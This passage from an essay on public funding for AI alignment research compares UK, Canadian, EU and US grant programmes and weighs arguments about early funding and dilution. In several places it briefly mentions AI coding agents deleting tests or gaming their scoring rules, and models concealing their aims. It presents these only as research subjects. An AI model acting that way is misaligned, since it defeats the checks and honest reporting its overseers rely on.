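compared with 777 at NSF. The 15 hours is a guess, but it would have to more than double before the Alignment Project cost applicants as much time per award.

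The institute had invited people "who may have never considered this topic before", and many of the applicants were probably new to the subject. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could make AI systems behave well. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The method might help with alignment, but researchers would have had reason to develop it anyway. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, has a project that is plainly about alignment. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

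Private money was important here too. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several philanthropic funders, alongside UKRI and government bodies in Canada and Australia. The institute's totals do not separate public from private money. These partners could have more influence than Open Philanthropy had at NSF in 2023, because they may score proposals themselves. The project was large even by private standards. Its launch budget alone was worth about $20 million, while Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

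Ministers justified this funding with the old argument about trust. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". So the autonomous systems programme's aim of getting people to accept AI did not require it to leave out alignment in 2019.

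In the same announcement, the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, applications were closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's counterpart to DARPA, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. At least three experts, two of them from outside ARIA, review each full proposal, but none of them can reject it (ARIA 2024). As at DARPA, the programme director has most of the say, recommending which projects to fund for the chief executive's approval. ARIA does not average the reviewers' scores, and it expects proposals to be very strong in some respects and weak in others. A proposal that two reviewers loved and two dismissed as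 science fiction would therefore have had a better chance at ARIA than at NSF.

The original plan was to get useful work out of powerful AI without having to trust it. People would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify what counted as safe. An AI system would design a controller for the grid and supply a proof that the controller met the specification, and a simple program would check the proof.

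ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory behind this. They went to universities in Britain, Italy and Estonia, but also to small companies, non-profits and two independent researchers. None of the last group could have led a team in UKRI's autonomous systems programme. Most of the projects are on the mathematics of models and proofs. One of the closest to earlier alignment research is Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, at the non-profit Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience.

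The next stage was to be much larger. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare bids for a single £18 million award, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. The winner, a non-profit, would develop the machine learning that the plan required. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no bid would win. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

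ARIA also dropped its planned funding for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call published that May, sought three to six teams to build software with mathematical proofs of its security, and another team to attack it. Proposals of up to five pages were due by 1 July and decisions by 31 July, and work was to begin on 1 September. ARIA expected each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing every eight weeks, more than the hypothetical $800,000 NSF grant had for renting GPUs over three years.

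This programme removed almost every practical obstacle to getting a grant, but it has moved away from alignment. Its work could still help with alignment, because a coding agent that must prove its code correct in every case, rather than pass a set of tests, has much less to gain from deleting the tests. Dalrymple makes a similar point about reward hacking. But the proof is only as good as the specification, as ARIA acknowledges, and most of the new money is for keeping out human and AI attackers.

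### Canada and the European Union

Canada's government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research charity, to run the grants programme of the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would start with known and emerging risks and leave the possible threat to human survival for later.

The first grants reflect that. In June 2025 CIFAR gave ten projects C$100,000 each for a year. Judging by the descriptions in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), about three are close to alignment. One uses debate between AI agents to improve their reasoning about human norms, another turns people's wishes into formal rules for agents, and a third, led by Bengio, looks for the hidden reasons behind a model's decisions. A fourth, on helping software engineers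 keep control of AI coding tools, might catch an agent that deletes its tests. The rest cover subjects such as misinformation, privacy and automated chemistry laboratories.

Later that year CIFAR gave C$700,000 each to two larger networks. They work on fake evidence in courts and bias against dialects, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. That brought its 2025 total to C$2.4 million. The three projects closest to alignment received about an eighth of this.

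Canada spent more on alignment once it joined the British project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects with C$165,000 each for the first year, or C$660,000 in all. One tests whether further training can reliably correct a model that games its rewards or hides its aims. Another estimates the risk of very rare failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will find no failures, so ordinary testing helps little. The third applies game theory to groups of AI agents. The fourth, which has the loosest connection to alignment, uses simulated physics data to study how models learn.

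*Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (CIFAR, 2025), CIFAR's second call of its own, listed alignment among its priorities. Computer scientists could take part, but the leader had to come from the social sciences or humanities and hold a post at a Canadian university. Newcomers had a fairer chance than usual, since the applicants' research record counted for only 15% of the score and the potential benefit to society for 35%. Experiments were harder to fit into the budget, because grants were worth up to C$70,000 a year and teams could spend no more than a fifth of that on computing. The maximum, C$14,000, would rent an H100 for roughly 3,600 hours at early 2026 prices. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and chose eight, according to *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026).

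The EU asked for "safe and secure AI" before any of these funders did, in the 2021 competition that ELSA won. It does not seem to have followed this with a call devoted to alignment. European researchers could seek British funding instead, because the Alignment Project accepted applications from institutions eligible for ERC grants, and ARIA's theory projects include teams in Pisa and Tallinn.

### The United States after 2023

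NSF does not appear to have held another call dedicated to AI safety in the two years after Safe Learning-Enabled Systems closed to proposals in January 2024, so American academics with alignment projects mostly had to enter the general competition again. *Artificial Intelligence*, part of NSF's 2026 budget request, lists the "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making", both familiar parts of trustworthy AI, among the basic AI research the agency would support.

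Funding from the general competition also looked less secure. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for 2026 by more than half, while keeping AI as a priority. If NSF had made half as many computing awards from the same number of proposals, the success rate would have fallen from 22% to 11%. An alignment researcher's chances would have depended heavily on how much NSF protected AI funding, and on whether it protected safety research within AI.

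The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, however, recommended a new programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA would lead it, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that works on AI testing. Less than a year later, DARPA and NSF announced a joint programme on these subjects in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). They began with a report and a request for information, which gathers researchers' views but gives them no money.

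The 2016 plan had described alignment research in more detail but assigned it to no agency. The 2025 plan named a leader and two partners, and they produced a programme. This is some evidence that the lack of an assignment mattered in 2016, but AI had also become far more important to the government by 2025, so agencies might have acted without being told.

AI Forge does not mention alignment in its title or its list of subjects, but it does list interpretability and control, which could both help with alignment. Unlike GARD, these subjects are not only about attackers. The programme's purpose is still national security. DARPA (2026) wants research that companies are neglecting, and hopes to reduce the risk enough for them to invest in it. NSF describes the goal as AI that is predictable, understandable to its operators and secure against attack. That description could cover a project on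 whether a model conceals its aims, but also a great deal of work on protecting military systems.

### Which obstacles are left

The table covers the main British and Canadian calls up to November 2026. It leaves out AI Forge, which opened with a request for information rather than a call for proposals.

| Call | Money | Open to | Planned wait for a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK systemic safety grants, 2024 | £8.5 million | Universities, companies and non-profits | About two months | 20 awards from 300+ applications |
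| UK Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5 million | Universities and non-profits in any country | Up to 12 weeks | Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | 8 to 10 weeks | 60 awards from 800+ applications |
| Safeguarded AI, theory | Part of £59 million | Winners included independent researchers | – | 22 projects |
| Safeguarded AI, machine learning, 2025 | £18 million | A single non-profit | – | Cancelled |
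| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity, 2026 | £20 million | Universities, companies and non-profits | One month | Up to seven teams planned; still open |
| Canadian Catalyst grants, first round, 2025 | C$1 million | Researchers at Canadian universities | – | 10 projects |
| Canadian Catalyst grants, second round, 2025 | Over C$1 million | Canadian academics, led by social sciences or humanities | About two months | 8 projects |

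Comparing the British institute's own calls gives the best idea of which change mattered most. Like the Alignment Project, the systemic safety grants promised quick decisions and accepted non-profits and companies, but only one winner in 20 was clearly working on alignment. The obvious difference is the subject of the call. The review process also changed, from one run by EPSRC and Innovate UK to one with alignment specialists on hand, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. But few researchers would have had reason to send an alignment proposal to a call about hospitals and banks, so the reviewers of the systemic grants probably didn't turn many down.

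A shortage of proposals no longer looks like a serious obstacle. The Alignment Project had nearly three times as many applicants as the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, and it turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist. Some of the rejected proposals were surely weak, but a funder with more money could probably have found more projects worth supporting.

Eligibility is wider, but people working alone still have few options. Applicants to the Alignment Project needed an organisation behind them, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, which is awkward for a small non-profit with no reserves. Computing is also easier to get because the project can offer cloud credits as well as money. But its entire £27 million (about $36 million) would have covered only about 7% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

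Researchers still cannot count on the money lasting. NSF ended its programme after two rounds, the Alignment Project did not hold the second round the government had promised for the summer of 2026, and ARIA cancelled its largest award while teams were preparing their bids. ARIA had a sensible reason for cancelling, and a funder that can start quickly will also find it easier to stop. But a doctorate takes several years, and CIFAR guaranteed its four alignment projects one year of funding, compared with the ten years the Leverhulme Trust had given Cambridge.

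## Whether earlier public funding would have helped or diluted alignment research

Alignment research would probably have gained from public money before 2023, but a vaguely worded call for proposals could have wasted most of it. In the online debate of early 2022 over NSF's request for topics, some researchers feared dilution, which they saw as worse than waste. They expected money and the name "AI safety" to spread to work that does little for the problem the name originally referred to, and they thought the field would be better off without NSF.

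### The case for early money

The argument that early grants would have helped runs as follows:

1. The field lacked trained researchers, and grants pay for doctoral students.
2. Universities respect NSF grants, so departments would have hired people who won them, and students would have seen a career in the subject.
3. Public money would have made the field less dependent on AI companies and a few donors.

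Private funders had more money than good applicants in 2022, as the opponents say, but not in earlier years. Farquhar's 2018 estimate of the whole field's spending was $9.09 million, so a public programme of $10 million a year would have roughly doubled it. A shortage of good applicants is also a reason to start training more of them early, since a doctorate takes about five years.

There is decent evidence that money can build a small field. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked at several examples, chosen partly because they resembled AI risk research as of mid-2016. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and requests for proposals, often work.

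His most thorough case is bioethics. Funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. One institute they paid for had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions needed advice on medical ethics, the bioethicists were ready to give it, unlike the doctors, who had neglected the subject. No American medical school that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

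Alignment researchers trained from 2016 would have been similarly well placed in 2023, when the British government suddenly wanted to hire them. But philanthropists provided most of the money for bioethics, with some from a federal agency for the humanities. Foundations can change course more easily than agencies. In another of Muehlhauser's cases, backers of conservative legal groups in the United States moved their money after a 1980 report criticised almost everything they had funded.

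The same study supports the claim about standing. In the 1980s a foundation paid for centres of law and economics at leading American law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. An NSF programme might have had a similar effect on computer science departments if its grants had gone to researchers at prominent universities.

The worry about relying on a few donors soon proved justified when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had become a major source of money for AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. The following July, Wentworth (2023) reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that funders had gone from having too few good projects to having too little money. According to one applicant who commented on the post, a private competition with $5 million to give had received 600 applications requesting about $150 million.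 Another commenter used a rough model to estimate that the good requests totaled only $2 million to $3 million, so the shortage may have been less severe than it looked.

A three-year NSF grant awarded in 2021 would have kept paying students after FTX failed, although public funding can end too, as NSF's programme did after two rounds.

### The case against

The opponents' argument also depends on a chain of steps:

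1. Officials and reviewers who do not know the problem choose the kinds of project they do know.
2. Academics describe their existing work as safety research to win the money.
3. These projects come to outnumber the original ones, so students learn the wrong subject and outsiders looking for an expert find the wrong person.
4. The field then makes less progress than it would have made without the money.

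If only the first two steps are right, the agency would have wasted money, but alignment researchers would have lost nothing. All four steps must be right for opponents to show that public funding would have harmed alignment research.

About 18% of the money in NSF's first round of AI safety awards, in 2023, went to projects related to alignment, which fits the first step well. Li's study of medical grants also gives a reason to expect this, since reviewers who worked on related subjects were better at identifying strong applications. The remaining steps need other evidence.

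### Safety research that measures ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are safer or just more capable. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They then measured the correlation between the models' ranks on capability and their ranks on a safety benchmark, where 100% means that the two rankings are identical and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

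| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on oversight) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28% |
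| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks track general ability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem, which means a researcher could report progress on them by using a larger model.

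This makes the second step of the opponents' argument plausible. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one of three causes of "safetywashing", their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. But they studied benchmarks, not grants, so we don't know how often applicants do this. They also name corporate public relations as a cause, and companies had plenty of reason to use the word "safety" loosely whether or not NSF called for proposals.

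The high score for "alignment" should be read with care, because MT-Bench measures whether people like a model's answers, which is close to task reliability. It would not detect a model that concealed its aims. Oversight researchers also used hard questions from QuALITY to test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. A more capable model will do better on such questions, but that does not make a method of supervising it a capability method. Ren and colleagues' claim that much of this research is repackaged capability work is therefore stronger than their correlations support.

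The lower half of the table is encouraging for a funder because it shows that benchmarks of what a model tends to do, such as flatter its user, can be quite separate from benchmarks of what it can do. A project to detect game-playing agents that exploit a faulty scoring rule would measure a tendency of this kind. An agency could ask applicants to show that a larger model alone would not produce the improvement they promise. NSF included a rule with much the same purpose in its 2023 call.

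### What happened to nanotechnology

One opponent of NSF funding named nanotechnology as a field that government money had derailed. Eric Drexler, who later wrote about AI for Bostrom's ERC project, had popularised the word in the 1980s for proposed tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Lane and Kalil, who had both promoted the initiative inside the White House, report in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005) that Congress provided $422 million for its first year, up from $270 million for similar research the year before, and that annual funding later passed $1 billion.

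Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that the initiative's supporters had taken the name "nanotechnology" but dropped its original subject. In his account, they first widened the definition to cover any technology with very small features, which let specialists in unrelated fields share in the excitement. Then they tried to exclude his original idea, partly because they feared that public alarm about its dangers would threaten their funding. Some people at the 2016 White House workshop on AI safety had the same fear about AI. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine on technology and society, none of the federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, including the exploratory experiments on it that the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, recommended in 2006.

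Lane and Kalil saw the same programme as a success. About two-thirds of the money went to university researchers, and universities hired staff and put up buildings for the subject. Between 1992 and 2003, nanoscale research rose from 1% to over 5% of papers in journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. But most of that period came before the initiative, and some of the growth may only reflect researchers adopting a fashionable new label.

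Nanotechnology is therefore a good example of a name changing its meaning as public money arrived, but a weaker example of public money damaging a field, because Drexler's subject might have done no better without the initiative. Many chemists doubted that his machines could work. Muehlhauser suggests that Drexler's supporters also hurt themselves by courting the public before doing much technical work and by disparaging the scientists whose help they needed, though he is very unsure how much this mattered. The initiative may even have helped indirectly. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics paid little explicit attention to building things atom by atom, but that there was active research on some technologies that might make it possible.

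Alignment researchers had an advantage over Drexler, who had no working atomic assembler to show sceptical chemists, because they could show sceptical computer scientists an agent that exploited its scoring rule. The 2016 plan's research on self-modifying machines was closer to Drexler's situation, and a broad programme might well have left it out.

### Whether the majority would set the standard

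Wentworth gave the fullest argument for the last two steps, in reply to a commenter who asked what would happen if alignment received $100 billion a year. He said he would rather the field had no funding than public funding. In his view, the typical researcher in a field, rather than the best one, determines which work succeeds. Psychology filled up with results that nobody could reproduce because the typical psychologist did not know enough statistics to reject them. If newcomers doing useless work made up 90% of alignment researchers, they would review the papers, award the grants and defend their own standards. Cancer research can survive having many such researchers because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no comparable test.

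One commenter objected that France, which pays for many permanent research posts in mathematics, had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the subject's best-known prize, against 15 for the much larger United States. Another replied that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas a paper on alignment can contain a valid proof that has nothing to do with real AI systems. This is a fair distinction, but if good alignment research is so hard to recognise, private foundations will struggle too. One commenter said that most private grantmakers relied on superficial signs.

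Wentworth answered that private funders had taken the problem seriously before it was fashionable, so they must have understood it to some extent. That is a good reason to trust the few early funders over a politician, but a weaker reason to trust them over an NSF officer who chose the subject in 2017, when it was hardly more fashionable.

Some evidence suggests that large amounts of new money make researchers more cautious. *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) argues that a multi-billion-dollar change in the budget of NIH, the medical research funder, led scientists towards safer, more average projects, and finds that they published 14% fewer papers. But this sum, like Wentworth's $100 billion, was far larger than the budget of any likely alignment programme. A funding call worth $10 million a year could not have replaced the private funders, so specialists could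 have ignored its standards if they disliked them.

NSF's 2023 programme is a small test of the argument. Most of its money went to other subjects, yet alignment researchers do not seem to have suffered. Two years later the Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications. ChatGPT had meanwhile drawn many people to the subject, which could have hidden some harm, but the programme clearly did not stop the field from growing.

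### Harmful research and narrower calls

Another objection in the 2022 debate was that public money might fund dangerous research. One commenter compared AI safety to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly to study it. The commenter believed that the federal government had funded a substantial part of this work, mostly through NIH, and wondered what would stop NSF from doing something similar in AI.

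The nearest equivalent would be safety research that makes AI more capable. People prefer capable assistants, so training a model to satisfy them may improve both its behaviour and its abilities. Wentworth thought this effect would make public funding harmful overall, but that seems unlikely given the scale of other spending. NSF's computing directorate alone spent $344 million on AI in 2021, much of it openly meant to make AI more capable. Even if a $10 million safety programme had been entirely capability research, it would have added only 3% to that, and companies were spending far more. A single dangerous discovery is a greater worry, because one laboratory can make one on a small budget.

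One supporter suggested limiting NSF's call to research on the inner workings of AI models. This would have helped to prevent vague grants, because reviewers could easily have told whether a proposal was on the subject. Such a call would have been practical in 2022, but not in 2016, when very few people were doing this work. A 2016 call could instead have been limited to reward hacking, using the examples in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

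Wentworth argued that researchers get good feedback on problems they can already see, but that the most dangerous problems are the ones they can't. If so, a narrow call for proposals that funds only measurable work may neglect the most dangerous problems. But private donors were already funding more speculative research, so a public agency could have funded the measurable work without anyone having to give up the speculative work.

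### What $10 million a year might have bought

Agencies can set money aside for a subject, but scientists may not want to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH applications to estimate how much money it takes to persuade them. He compared the wording of each targeted call with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

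One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. A robustness researcher who took up reward hacking would probably move at least that far.

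Suppose NSF had spent $10 million a year on alignment from 2016 to 2022, $70 million in total. The estimates assume that a computer scientist could get NSF's average grant, $198,000 a year for three years, without changing subject, that Myers's fourfold ratio also holds in computing, and that nobody received a second grant. The last row also assumes that each further standard deviation quadruples the required funding again, which Myers did not test.

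| Distance from current work | Price per year | Researchers at any one time | Grants over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already close to alignment | $198,000 | 50 | 118 |
| One standard deviation | $792,000 | 13 | 29 |
| Two standard deviations | $3.2 million | 3 | 7 |

Myers's dollar figures reflect the higher cost of medical research. At those figures, one standard deviation would cost about $1.3 million a year, and the programme could support seven or eight researchers at a time. Even 13 established academics would have been a large addition to the 37 full-time specialists Leech knew of in 2020.

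These prices are probably too high for AI. Part of the cost in medicine is equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, whereas a computer scientist can study a new problem on the same GPUs. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition also drew plenty of teams with grants much smaller than NSF's, although some of them may have planned to stay close to their existing work. Myers also estimated *expected* funding, which depends on both the chance of winning and the size of the grant, so an agency could have attracted people partly by accepting more applications.

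Myers's results support both sides. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to a scientist's earlier work influenced who applied much more than money did. A call for safety research would therefore have attracted mainly people from the nearest established fields, as the opponents feared. But Myers also found that targeted calls drew more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The director of one NIH institute said that such calls could open up neglected fields and support risky work that might do badly in ordinary review.

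Established scientists may not stay, either. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), a summary written for an advocacy group of an earlier version of Myers's paper, says that many returned to their old interests when the grant ended. A single round of alignment grants might have kept such scientists working on alignment for only three years.

Doctoral students would have been a better investment because they have no established subject to give up. At the University of North Carolina rates used for the $800,000 grant, a student costs about $95,000 a year including overhead. If half of the $10 million had gone to students, it would have supported

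5,000,000 ÷ 95,000 ≈ 53 students

at a time, and those who started in 2016 could have finished by 2021. How many would have worked on alignment depends on the call. If the share were 18%, as in NSF's first round in 2023, it would be about 10. Added to Leech's 37 specialists, they would have enlarged the field by about a quarter, but 43 of the 90 people now working under its name would have been doing something else. If a stricter call had raised the share to 80%, an invented figure, 42 students would have worked on alignment and the field would have more than doubled.

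### When each side would be right

In the version with 10 alignment students, supporters and opponents would both be partly right, because there would be more alignment research but the name would mean less. The opponents would be right about the overall effect only if the other 43 could hold back the specialists, for example by controlling the grants, academic posts or conference places that the specialists needed. That was unlikely while private donors paid for most alignment research and much of it appeared outside conferences. It would become more likely if public money replaced private money, or if governments started choosing their advisers from among the grant winners.

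Earlier public funding would have helped if an agency had named a specific alignment problem, given people who understood it a real say in choosing projects, and funded the work long enough for students to finish. In 2017, a $10 million programme could have doubled the field's budget. In 2022, when a commenter on Wentworth's post put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at over $70 million, the same amount would have been a much smaller addition, and its main benefits would have been academic standing and some protection against the loss of a donor.
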